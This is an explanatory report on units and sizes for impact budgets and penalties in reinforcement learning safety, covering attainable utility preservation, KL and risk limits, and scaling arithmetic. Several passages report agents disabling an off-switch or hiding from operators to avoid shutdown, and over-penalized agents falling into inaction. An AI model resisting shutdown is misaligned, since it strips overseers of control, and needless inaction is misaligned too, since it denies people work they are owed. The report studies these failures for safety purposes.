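# Choosing Units and Magnitudes for Impact Budgets in Reinforcement Learning Agents

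## What an impact budget is

An impact budget is a limit on how much a reinforcement learning agent may change its surroundings while it carries out a task. The agent may pursue the task freely within that limit, but it may not follow a plan that exceeds it, however well the plan would score. The idea comes from AI safety research, where the main alternative is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to the change the agent causes. Researchers also limit how far an agent departs from a trusted way of acting and how much risk it takes, and "budget" alone can refer to any of these limits.

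Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. Training changes the policy to increase total reward, usually with a discount factor γ just below 1 that makes later reward count for less. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. Much of this report also uses a "no-op", written ∅, the action of doing nothing.

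Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, imagine a robotic assistant in a factory and worry that it might spill paint, among other accidents. Suppose the robot earns reward for carrying an open bucket of paint to a workbench. The reward doesn't depend on whether paint ends up on the floor. If a bumpy shortcut saves a second, a well-trained robot will take it and spill some of the paint.

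In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrate the same problem with a robot that is moving a box and has a vase in its path. They argue that a designer who rewards only one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to all the others, so the agent may accept major disruption for a tiny gain. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but it wouldn't cover electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list every way to do damage in advance. The safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), defines a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. By this definition, paint on the floor is a side effect, unlike paint on the workpiece.

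Two general remedies avoid the list. With λ for the penalty weight and B for the budget, they are:

$$\text{penalty form:}\quad \max_{\pi}\ \text{reward}(\pi)-\lambda\cdot\text{impact}(\pi)$$

$$\text{budget form:}\quad \max_{\pi}\ \text{reward}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{impact}(\pi)\le B$$

As early as 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested both penalizing "change to the environment" and giving the agent "a limited 'budget' of impact". They don't develop the budget idea further, and turn instead to what they regard as the real difficulty, defining change formally. Most later work took up the penalty. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) found that most proposals in the literature fit a single formula, the specified reward minus λ times the deviation from some baseline.

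The designer has to choose a different number in each form. A λ of 2 means that each unit of impact reduces the reward by two points, so interpreting it requires knowing both scales. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ generally has to convert between units in addition to its other roles. B is only an amount of impact. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) include this point in *Position*, as part of a general argument for using limits instead of fixed penalties in deep learning.

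The forms can also lead to different behaviour. Give the paint robot three plans:

- It can stand still, for no reward and no impact.
- It can cover the bucket and go the long way round, for 5 points of reward and 3 of impact.
- It can cut across and spill, for 10 points of reward and 5 of impact.

A budget of 4 on every run selects the careful plan, which takes the long way round. No penalty weight selects it, because the spill scores best below λ = 2 and standing still scores best above it. The careful plan has an impact of 3 and earns less than the 6 points that a straight line between the other two plans would give at that impact. If it earned 7, any weight between 1.5 and about 2.3 would select it. Budgets and penalties often select the same plan, but Ramirez and colleagues show that they can differ when the trade-off curve dips below a straight line between two of its points.

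### Impact, divergence and risk

Measuring impact requires a baseline to compare the world with. Amodei and colleagues reject the simplest baseline, the starting state, because an agent penalized for every difference from it will resist changes caused by people and natural processes. A better baseline is what would have happened had the agent stayed passive, but a robot carrying a heavy box can have an impact just by stopping abruptly. Amodei and colleagues therefore also suggest using a known safe policy as the baseline.

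Turner and colleagues compare each action with the no-op at the same moment. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), does not look at floors or vases directly. It takes a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own Q-function, and adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

The impact figures for the paint robot could come about as follows, with invented Q-values and each route treated as a single action.

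| Auxiliary goal | No-op | Long way, bucket covered | Short way, with spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the floor clean | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Move the crates | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Paint the doors | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Summed absolute change | 0 | 3 | 5 |

One of the careful route's three penalty points comes from an improvement, since the robot ends up nearer the doors. Turner and colleagues chose to penalize gains as well as losses because an agent that expects its operators to switch it off can raise its ability to reach almost any goal by hiding from them, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated goals were enough to keep the agent from causing side effects in their small grid environments.

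Divergence is about the agent's choices and ignores their consequences. The designer picks a reference policy and measures how far the agent's action probabilities have moved away from it, commonly with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}$$

With the natural logarithm, the divergence is measured in nats. If the trusted robot goes the long way nine times in ten, a new robot that splits evenly between the routes has a divergence of about 0.51 nats, and one that goes the short way nine times in ten has a divergence of about 1.76 nats. These figures would be the same if both routes were harmless. The divergence is infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a standard use of the divergence,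 as a regularizer that keeps a learned policy close to a prior over actions.

For risk, the designer must first name a harm. Let the cost c_t be 1 at any step where paint hits the floor and 0 otherwise. A limit on expected cost then reads:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose constraints of this general kind as the standard way to write safety requirements. Their variants include a cap on the probability that total cost reaches some level C, and a cap on the average cost over the worst few outcomes. The choice of cap can change which of two robots ranks as safer, even if both have the same average cost. If one robot spills once in every tenth shift, and another spills ten times in one shift out of a hundred and never in the rest, both average 0.1 spills a shift. The second robot does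 better under a cap on the probability of any spill, and the first does better under a cap on the probability of ten spills.

Behavior can easily score high on one of the three measures and low on another. An untried route that spills nothing is high in divergence and low in the other two. A robot that faithfully copies a careless reference policy has zero divergence but still causes spills. This is why more than one budget is desirable, but multiple budgets are hard to combine because there is no natural rate for converting nats into spills.

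### Why not add the penalties up?

Designers routinely handle several concerns by subtracting them all from the reward, each with its own weight. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes a typical walking robot, whose reward combines forward speed with a bonus for staying alive, a penalty for energy use and a penalty for how hard the feet hit the floor.

What goes wrong is mostly arithmetic. The careful paint route earns 5 points. Suppose the designer subtracts 2 for impact, 2 for noise and 2 for energy. Any one of these leaves a worthwhile plan, and together they leave −1, while standing still costs nothing on any count and scores 0. Every penalty that the no-op escapes tilts the comparison a little further towards the no-op, whatever the concern behind it. (A divergence penalty is different, since its zero lies at the reference policy. If that policy is an active one, standing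 still costs something too.)

Even a single penalty can be large enough to keep an agent from doing its task. Turner and colleagues found that with λ above 1, their agent never reached the goal. Reaching it ended the episode and removed the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, which on their normalized scale incurred a penalty of exactly λ, more than the reward of 1. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, extend the AUP penalty to language-model agents by summing several overseers' concern about each proposed action. They prove that under mild conditions, some weight always exists beyond which the agent picks the baseline action every time. They treat this as a safety guarantee, but also say that too much conservatism "paralyzes the agent". The problem is worse in highly sensitive environments. Lindner and colleagues observe that where small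 movements change everything downstream, ordinary actions all look like large impacts.

The best direct evidence on adding penalties comes from *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021). The simulated agent had to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. The researchers tried seven weights for each requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for every combination. With the first requirement alone, all seven weights satisfied it, and many still let the agent do its task well. With two requirements, 2 of 49 runs met both and still performed well. With all three, none of the 343 runs did. Agents ignored the rules when the weights were low and were distracted from the goal when they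 were high, so the experiment is more about the difficulty of finding weights than about paralysis. A finer grid might have found weights that worked, but it would have required many more training runs.

Roy and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each requirement instead of a weighted penalty. A robot that earns 5 points and incurs three costs of 2, each with a cap of 3, keeps all 5 points because no cost exceeds its cap. Ray and colleagues give a related reason for using thresholds, which is that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point past which further reducing the unwanted behavior doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. A weighted penalty keeps lowering the score beyond that point. Another way to stop penalties from adding up is to act only on the largest violation. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative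 Targets* (2026) does this after normalizing the violations of a robot's constraints, so a new constraint can be added without retuning the others.

Agents trained with penalties can remain active if they are also rewarded for good behavior. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained language-model agents with penalties for specific bad actions, such as destructive shell commands. With the penalty as the only signal, task success fell to zero in every run, which they call the "inaction trap". When they kept the reward for success and also gave credit for compliant actions, the agents kept acting. On a benchmark of terminal tasks, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode while productive ones rose from about 4 to about 13, although the small model they used rarely solved these tasks under either scheme. The result may not carry over to impact penalties, which apply to nearly everything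 an agent does, because *RLVP* penalizes only actions that a rule can identify as bad.

Limits can also lower an agent's return. On the Safety Gym tasks of Ray and colleagues, the two methods that came close to respecting the cost limit earned only about a quarter to a third of the return of an agent without one. Those experiments combined all hazards into a single cost with a single limit.

### Unit, size and period

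A designer who sets a budget of "impact at most B" has to decide three things, one of which is the unit. Multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten multiplies the AUP penalty by ten without changing anything in the factory, so designers divide the penalty by a reference amount. The unit also determines which impacts the budget treats as equal. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant that is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. A kilogram of oxygen then counts the same as a kilogram of poison, so tightening the limit reduces the mass of waste but doesn't steer the plant towards a reaction whose waste is harmless.

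The size of the budget also has to be chosen. At B = 0 the paint robot can only stand still, and at B = 5 or more the budget is slack, meaning that it doesn't change what the robot does. The budget is binding and useful only between those values. Finding that range requires knowledge of the task. Roy and colleagues note that intuition alone is a poor guide to setting thresholds on arbitrary cost functions, and that earlier researchers had to train an unconstrained agent first to see what costs were typical. They instead budget only the share of time in which a stated behaviour occurs, so that every threshold is a probability with a plain meaning.

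The last decision, which is easy to overlook, is the period over which to count the agent's impact. Limiting time on lava to 1% allows ten steps on lava in a thousand-step episode, and all ten may be consecutive. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early proposal for AUP that uses the term "impact budget", adds up the scaled penalties over a whole plan and resets the total after a long fixed epoch. It also identifies a loophole in counting only future penalties. Suppose a button is worth pressing at most five times in any one plan. The agent can press it without success, make a new plan that ignores the earlier presses, and repeat this indefinitely. The paper proposes carrying past penalties forward into any plan that involves acting.

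Capping the average impact over runs, instead of the impact of each run, loosens a budget further. Under a cap of 4 on each run, the paint robot took the careful route and earned 5 points. Under a cap of 4 on average, it earns more by spilling paint on four runs out of five and standing still on the fifth. It then averages 8 points a run, with an average impact of exactly 4. More generally, Roy and colleagues note that the best policy under limits on expected cost may have to randomize.

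## How changes of unit alter what an agent does

Before fixing any number, a designer can find out what it depends on by rescaling one quantity, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. Counting task reward in different points or impact in smaller units changes nothing in the factory, so if the agent behaves differently, the number has meaning only in those units. It is best to run this test on a short list of plans with known rewards and impacts, because a trained agent's behaviour varies between training runs even without rescaling.

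In this example, an agent can either take an action with a reward of 1 and an impact of 0.3 or choose a no-op with a reward and an impact of 0. One designer sets a penalty weight of λ = 2, and another sets an impact budget of 0.5.

| Version | Reward | Impact | Score with λ = 2 | Budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4, taken | permitted, taken |
| All rewards divided by 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5, refused | permitted, taken |
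| Unit of impact halved | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2, refused | forbidden |

Dividing the rewards by 10 stops the penalized agent from acting, while the agent with a budget continues to act. Halving the unit of impact stops both agents, because it doubles the measured impact of the same physical change to 0.6. To restore the original behaviour after halving the unit, the designer of the penalized agent has to lower λ to 1, and the designer of the agent with a budget has to raise the budget to 1.

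λ is an amount of reward per unit of impact, so it has to change whenever the unit of reward or the unit of impact does, while a budget has to change only with the unit of impact.

Lindner and colleagues make an exception for measures such as AUP, where they see no need for λ to convert units because these measures, like the task reward, already measure utility. But two quantities can both be utilities and still have unrelated units. As Overman and Bayati note, auxiliary rewards are meaningful only up to a positive affine transformation, so a designer can multiply them by any positive number and add any constant without changing the goals they describe.

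The choice of units also affects how λ can be interpreted. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that collects much of the work on AUP, Turner (2022) suggests loosely reading λ as the designer's belief about how badly specified the task reward might be. This reading works only once the units are fixed, because dividing the rewards by 10 makes the same λ ten times as strict without any change in the designer's beliefs.

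One partial remedy is to bound the reward. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) recommends a bounded task utility and an unbounded penalty, so that a huge gain cannot justify a huge impact, but it describes the penalty weight λ only as "some scaling factor". If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the no-op scores 0, no action with an impact above 1/λ can beat the no-op. With λ = 2 that ceiling is 0.5, the same as the budget in the example, although the penalty also discourages actions below the ceiling. But the ceiling is proportional to the largest possible reward, so if that reward falls to 0.1, the ceiling falls to 0.05.

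### Which changes are harmless

The example extends to any list of plans. Let c be a positive number and b a constant that the designer adds to the total for every plan, including doing nothing. The table gives the adjustment that keeps the agent's choice the same.

| Change | Penalty weight λ | Budget B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all rewards by c | multiply by c | leave alone |
| Add b to all rewards | leave alone | leave alone |
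| Multiply all impacts by c | divide by c | multiply by c |
| Add b to all impacts | leave alone | add b |

With R for a plan's reward and I for its impact, the multiplications follow from three lines of algebra:

$$cR-(c\lambda)I=c\,(R-\lambda I)$$

$$R-\frac{\lambda}{c}\,(cI)=R-\lambda I$$

$$cI\le cB\iff I\le B$$

The careful plan becomes available to the paint robot at a budget of 3 and the spill at 5, whatever the scale of the rewards. If the designer doubles all the impact values, the thresholds become 6 and 10. The gap between them grows from 2 to 4, but their ratio stays at 5 to 3. A change of unit therefore alters a safety margin stated as a difference but not one stated as a ratio.

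If each plan has only one possible outcome, a budgeted agent's choice stays the same under more changes than the table lists. The agent takes the best plan within the limit, so only the order of the rewards matters. Squaring rewards of 0, 5 and 10 to get 0, 25 and 100 would not change the robot's choice under any budget, but it would change the weights at which a penalized robot spills. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares average rewards, and squaring the rewards can change which plan has the highest average.

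In the last row of the table, the penalty works better than the budget. Suppose a designer measures impact from the starting state, and other workers and machines add 0.4 to it whatever the robot does. The action from the example now has a measured impact of 0.7, and the no-op has 0.4. With λ = 2 they score −0.4 and −0.8, so the action still scores 0.4 higher. But the budget of 0.5 forbids the action, because the background changes use up 0.4 of it. The budget, unlike the penalty weight, therefore needs impact to be measured from the right zero. AUP sets that zero by comparing each action with the no-op at the same moment.

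Turner proves the corresponding results for AUP, where rewards enter twice, once as the task and once as the auxiliary goals. If the designer replaces every auxiliary reward R_i with cR_i + b, each optimal Q-value becomes

$$Q_i'(s,a)=c\,Q_i(s,a)+\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

The penalty is a sum of differences between Q-values, so the added constant cancels and the penalty is multiplied by c. (Dividing it by the penalty of another action would also cancel c.) If the designer instead replaces the task reward R with cR + b, multiplying λ by c leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

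The cancellation assumes that the agent keeps collecting the constant b forever, whichever action it takes. That assumption can fail in a task that ends. If the agent collects nothing after the end, adding 0.1 to every auxiliary reward raises the value of continuing by up to 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 25 at γ = 0.996, but doesn't raise the value of finishing. Without normalization, completing the task would then look like a much larger impact.

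The agents in the thesis cannot be ranked by caution from λ alone, because the experiments scale the penalty and the task reward differently. The experiments in small gridworlds use λ = 0.67 and divide the summed penalty by the total of the no-op's Q-values. The experiments in SafeLife, a more complex environment based on Conway's Game of Life, average the changes with no further division and raise λ to 0.1 over the course of training. A later gridworld experiment also uses an average, with λ = 0.01, but multiplies the task reward by 1 − γ because the agent can collect that reward at many steps. With γ = 0.996 the multiplier is 0.004, so by Turner's result this λ is equivalent to 2.5 on the original reward.

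### What else sets the scale of an impact measure

A designer can rescale an impact measure by accident, most simply by changing the number of auxiliary goals. If the measure adds up the changes, doubling the number of similar goals roughly doubles the reading for the same spill. Averaging avoids this, but adding goals that the agent doesn't affect then lowers the reading. The paint spill changes the three original goals by a total of 5, or 1.67 on average. If the designer adds three goals about a distant loading dock, which no route affects, the sum is still 5 but the average falls to 0.83, so the same budget on the average allows twice as much change to the original goals.

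Overman and Bayati add up the changes in their overseers' scores without a scaling term, because their method tunes λ during operation. This feedback can correct for a change in the number of overseers. If a designer used the same sum with a fixed budget, nothing would correct for that change, and each new overseer would tighten the limit.

The range of each auxiliary reward matters more than how many there are. Multiplying all of them by the same factor is an ordinary change of unit, but multiplying just one can change which plan has the larger impact. In the paint example, the careful route changes the three goals by 1, 1 and 1, and the spill changes them by 3, 0 and 2. If the designer had scored the goal of moving the crates on a scale five times as large, the careful route would total 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 and the spill would still total 5. No budget on that measure could permit the careful route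 and forbid the spill. Resetting λ or B can correct for a change of the common unit, but not for a change in the relative weights of the goals.

The planning horizon has a similar effect. If auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, a Q-value can be as high as 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 250 at γ = 0.996. But Turner also proves a limit on the impact of reversible moves. If the agent can reliably get from one state to another and back in at most k steps each way, the best achievable value of any such goal differs between the two states by at most

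$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}$$

For k = 5, this bound is about 4.1 at γ = 0.9 and 5.0 at γ = 0.996. Lengthening the horizon therefore raises the largest possible permanent loss 25-fold but hardly changes the bound for a move that the agent can undo in five steps. As a share of the maximum, that bound falls from 41% to 2%. This fits Turner's observation that low values of γ in the gridworlds led to a substantial penalty for merely moving around, even after normalization.

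The length of the comparison with inaction can matter just as much. In one of Turner's examples, the agent will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step it stays on. Compared with waiting one step, disabling the switch immediately has a measured impact of only 1, because an agent that waits could still disable it at the next step. Compared with waiting until the shutdown happens, the impact is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996. A budget of 10 would therefore permit the action under the one-step comparison but forbid it under the longer one. In Turner's experiments, the version of AUP that looked only one step ahead failed the shutdown test at the default λ of 0.67.

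The fineness of the action steps also affects the total. Suppose the robot's ability to move the crates is 8 at the start, drops to 5 while it blocks an aisle, and returns to 8 when it leaves. Treated as a single action, the trip has an impact of 0 on this goal. Treated as two actions, it has an impact of 3 + 3 = 6. To state this generally, write V_i(s_k) for the agent's best achievable value on goal i after k steps, and assume that waiting would leave that value where it is. The triangle inequality then gives:

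$$\left|V_i(s_n)-V_i(s_0)\right|\le\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|V_i(s_k)-V_i(s_{k-1})\right|$$

Splitting an action into finer steps can raise the total measured impact or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. No single conversion factor can correct for this, because splitting adds nothing when the agent moves steadily in one direction but can add a great deal when it moves back and forth. Dividing by the impact of a reference action doesn't help if that action is still measured as a single step. A robot upgraded from 10 commands a second to 100 could exceed an unchanged budget while moving exactly as it did before.

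### Scale inside the training algorithm

A budget passes the reward-rescaling test as a statement of what the agent should do. The algorithm that enforces the budget may still fail it. Lagrangian methods, which are a common choice, learn a penalty weight during training by raising it while the cost is over the limit and lowering it otherwise:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\text{cost}-B)\big)$$

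Here η is a step size. If the rewards are multiplied by 10, the weight must be ten times as large to have the same effect. If η is 0.1 and the agent overspends by 1 throughout, the weight takes 20 updates to reach 2 and 200 to reach 20. The limit is the same, but the agent violates it for much longer during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) address this in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* by reweighting the two objectives so that training doesn't depend on their relative numerical scale. With the reweighting, learning was nearly identical across reward scales spanning two orders of magnitude.

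Normalization inside the algorithm can also change units. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same task and scores each by its distance from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot models that turn images and instructions into actions, normalizes reward and cost separately before combining them. Dividing every reward by 10 therefore doesn't change the normalized reward. But the unit now depends on the group, so if all the attempts have nearly the same cost, a trivial difference can count as a large one. *SafeDojo* also sets a budget on a measure of the cost itself, which doesn't have this problem.

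The effect of a weight also depends on whether the algorithm normalizes reward and costs before or after combining them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if normalization comes after, changing the weight on one constraint also changes the influence of the other terms. Suppose the reward and two costs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and both costs have a weight of 1. The combined score has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73, so each term enters the update with a coefficient of about 0.58. Raising the weight on the first cost to 3 increases the standard deviation to √11, or about 3.32. The coefficient on the second cost then drops to about 0.30, even though its weight is still 1.

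### What kind of scale each quantity has

Probability always runs from 0 to 1, so designers cannot rescale it. A 1% limit on the chance of a spill means the same thing to all designers who agree on what a spill is and what period the limit covers. An expected number of spills also has a fixed zero and a natural unit, but it depends on whether an accident that leaves forty drops counts as one spill or forty.

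KL divergence is always zero at the reference policy. Its unit depends only on the base of the logarithm, so it can be converted exactly. For example, the robot that splits evenly between its routes has a divergence of 0.51 nats, or 0.74 bits. Changing the task reward's units doesn't directly affect this measurement. But even though the unit is well defined, the same divergence can allow different amounts of harm.

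Most impact measures have a zero set by the baseline and an arbitrary unit. Once the designer has settled the auxiliary goals, the horizon and the action steps, they can meaningfully say that the spill has 5/3 the impact of the careful route, but not yet that an impact of 5 is large. Task reward has an arbitrary zero as well as an arbitrary unit. The designer therefore has to construct a unit for an impact budget, whereas a probability limit doesn't require choosing one and a divergence budget can take its unit from the logarithm.

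## Setting a unit of impact by normalization or a reference action

A designer can give an impact measure a unit by dividing each reading by the impact of a small, familiar action. A reading of 8 then means eight times the impact of that action. The designer can also divide by the total value the agent could still achieve if it waited, so that a reading of 0.08 means a change worth 8% of that total. Turner proposed using the small action in 2018, but the gridworld experiments that followed in 2019 used the total.

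### One paperclip as the unit

Turner's 2018 proposal, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, assumes that designers could hardly work out a sensible penalty scale by themselves. The designer instead builds a device that makes one paperclip, using a tiny amount of energy, whenever the agent signals it. Sending this signal is the reference action. At every time step, the agent estimates how much sending it now would change its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. This estimate is the unit of impact, called ImpactUnit, and the agent can compute it without making any paperclips.

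Each auxiliary goal in this version is a utility function that scores every possible future between 0 and 1, with a score of 0 once someone has switched the agent off. In theory, the set of goals contains every computable utility function, with more weight on the simpler ones. The penalty for an action is the weighted sum of the absolute changes in how well the agent could do on each goal, and it also lies between 0 and 1.

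The designer then chooses a whole number N, the number of units the agent may spend, and the agent scores each plan as follows, where u is its task utility:

$$\text{score}(\text{plan})=u(\text{plan})-\sum_{k}\frac{\text{Penalty}(a_k)}{N\cdot\text{ImpactUnit}}$$

Two optional safeguards protect against a reference action that has an unusually large impact. The agent can also estimate the impact of 50 similar actions and keep the smallest estimate above zero. It can then compare that estimate with all its earlier ones and again keep the smallest above zero. These steps are meant to keep the unit no larger than the impact of one paperclip, so that errors should make the agent too cautious rather than too bold.

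The proposal also adds a fixed penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to increase ImpactUnit, because a larger unit would make other impacts look smaller. If ImpactUnit is exactly zero, every action except the no-op receives the same penalty. Since no plan has a utility above 1, the penalty is always enough to make the no-op the better choice.

The agent computes each action's penalty twice, once for the moment after the action and once for the end of the plan, and uses the larger result. This catches both temporary gains in ability and slow-moving consequences. But the agent calculates the paperclip's impact only for the moment after the action, to isolate the effect of the resources used.

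### Why N works as a cap

Although the proposal describes N as an impact budget, the formula is a penalty with a weight of 1/(N · ImpactUnit). It limits impact only because the task utility is bounded, which gives the ceiling of 1/λ described earlier. Here that ceiling is N units. An action a can beat the no-op only if its utility, minus its scaled penalty, is at least the utility of doing nothing. Rearranging gives:

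$$\frac{\text{Penalty}(a)}{\text{ImpactUnit}}\;\le\;N\,\big(u(a)-u(\varnothing)\big)\;\le\;N$$

The last step holds because both utilities lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1. *Towards a New Impact Measure* states as a corollary that the agent never selects an action whose scaled penalty exceeds 1. The bound also applies to whole plans, because later actions can add to the total but never reduce it. If the designer let utility range from 0 to 10, the agent could use up to 10N units, and the 1.01 penalty would no longer deter it.

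The agent is often limited to less than N units of impact, because the middle term of the inequality caps its impact at N times the utility it gains by acting. If doing nothing already yields a utility of 0.9, the agent can gain at most 0.1, so its impact will be at most a tenth of N.

The penalty also affects choices below the cap. Suppose N is 2 and an agent can do a job in a sloppy way, with a utility of 1 and an impact of 1.9 units, or a careful way, with a utility of 0.6 and an impact of 0.5 units. Under a true budget of 2 units, the agent would choose the sloppy way. Under the formula, the sloppy way scores 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and the careful way scores 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, so the agent chooses the careful one. A designer might well prefer this, but it means that N sets both the size of the budget and the penalty for each unit of impact within it.

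### A worked example with paint

In a small example from the proposal, an agent stands next to a bucket of paint, and its task is to get the adjacent square painted. It can knock over the bucket (which paints the square), walk into a closet through a one-way door, or do nothing. The table shows how well the agent could still do on each of four equally weighted auxiliary goals after each action.

| Auxiliary goal | No-op | Paint | Enter closet |
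|---|---|---|---|
| Square is painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square is unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent is in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent is outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty (average absolute change) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After a no-op, the agent can still reach every goal. Painting the square rules out leaving it unpainted, and entering the closet rules out both painting and getting back outside. The proposal sets ImpactUnit to 0.5 and N to 1. Painting then scores 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, doing nothing scores 0, and entering the closet scores −1, so the agent paints the square and then does nothing.

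Changing the unit changes the decision:

| ImpactUnit | N | Cost of painting, in units | Score for painting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | paint |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 | do nothing |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.375 | paint |

The paint is the same in every row. In the second row, the reference action is milder, so painting the square exceeds the one-unit budget. In the third row, a larger N allows it. The example also shows that the agent is penalized for the change its designer asked for. Painting the square is the whole task, but it has a penalty of 0.25 because it forecloses the opposite goal. N therefore has to cover the impact of the task itself before it can allow any side effects.

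### Dividing by everything the agent could achieve

Turner and colleagues let the designer divide either by the penalty of a mild action or by a quantity they call SCALE:

$$\text{SCALE}(s)=\sum_{i}Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

SCALE is the agent's total ability to achieve its auxiliary goals after one step of inaction. The auxiliary rewards must be positive, since otherwise this total could be zero or negative. The weight λ multiplies Penalty/SCALE.

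The paint robot from earlier in this report shows how the two divisors differ. Its no-op values of 10, 8 and 6 give a SCALE of 24. The reference action is tightening one loose bolt, which changes the three values by a total of 0.5. The raw penalty is 3 for the careful route and 5 for the spill.

| Situation | Careful route, in bolts | Spill, in bolts | Careful route, share of SCALE | Spill, share of SCALE |
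|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original factory | 6 | 10 | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| All auxiliary rewards multiplied by 10 | 6 | 10 | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| No-op values double, changes stay the same | 6 | 10 | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Tightening a bolt has twice the impact | 3 | 5 | 12.5% | 20.8% |

Both divisors remove the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards. The third row could describe a move to a larger factory, where the robot has twice as much to achieve but the spill does the same damage. A limit of 15% of SCALE would forbid the spill in the original factory but permit it in the larger one, while a limit of eight bolts would forbid it in both. In the fourth row the bolts are stiffer, and the limit of eight bolts permits the spill. A reference action therefore keeps its unit constant across tasks only if the action has about the same impact in each task. SCALE instead keeps constant the reading for an action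 that destroys the agent's ability to achieve any auxiliary goal, which is exactly 1 in every task.

(Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards changes only the readings based on SCALE.)

A limit in bolts or paperclips is much easier to explain than a percentage of SCALE. A designer can tell a factory manager that the robot may have as much impact as tightening eight bolts would, and the manager can object that this sounds too little for moving a pallet. The manager can't picture "at most 15% of SCALE", which could mean losing 15% of the ability to achieve each of 30 random goals, or losing all of it for four or five of them.

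But describing a plan's impact as "N paperclips" can also mislead, because the phrase only compares measured impacts and is only as trustworthy as the impact measure. A plan measured at 1,000 units needn't resemble making 1,000 paperclips. It might be a single action that makes one goal permanently unachievable.

### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid environments, using SCALE as the divisor. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing. It usually earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. The researchers subtracted 2 from its performance score if it caused the environment's side effect, but the agent never observed this deduction. By default, there were 30 auxiliary reward functions, each assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1, and λ was 0.67.

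The main AUP agent planned with a perfect model of the environment and compared the results of acting with those of waiting, up to nine steps later. A simpler model-free version learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes and looked only one step ahead. The table compares both with a standard agent that had no penalty.

| Environment | Side effect to avoid | Standard agent | Model-free AUP | Planning AUP |
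|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner | fails | passes | passes |
| Damage | bumping into a pacing human | fails | passes | passes |
| Correction | disabling the off-switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Offset | rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the conveyor belt | passes | passes | passes |
| Interference | stopping a pallet on its way to a human | passes | passes | passes |

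Other variants changed the baseline or penalized only losses of ability, and each failed in at least one environment. None of them changed the divisor. The experiments are good evidence that AUP can work with SCALE, but they don't test the paperclip unit.

The researchers also varied λ for the model-free agent. In Options, small values of λ let side effects return. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal, because finishing the episode incurs a penalty of exactly λ. This threshold was the same in every environment and for every random set of auxiliary rewards. That consistency is the clearest benefit of normalizing by SCALE, because a designer can know before training that λ = 2 is too high for a task that ends with a reward of 1.

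The same arithmetic shows how much impact is left for the rest of the task. Let x be the total impact along the way, as a multiple of SCALE, and ignore discounting. Finishing is worthwhile only if 1 − λ(1 + x) is positive, which means:

$$x<\frac{1}{\lambda}-1$$

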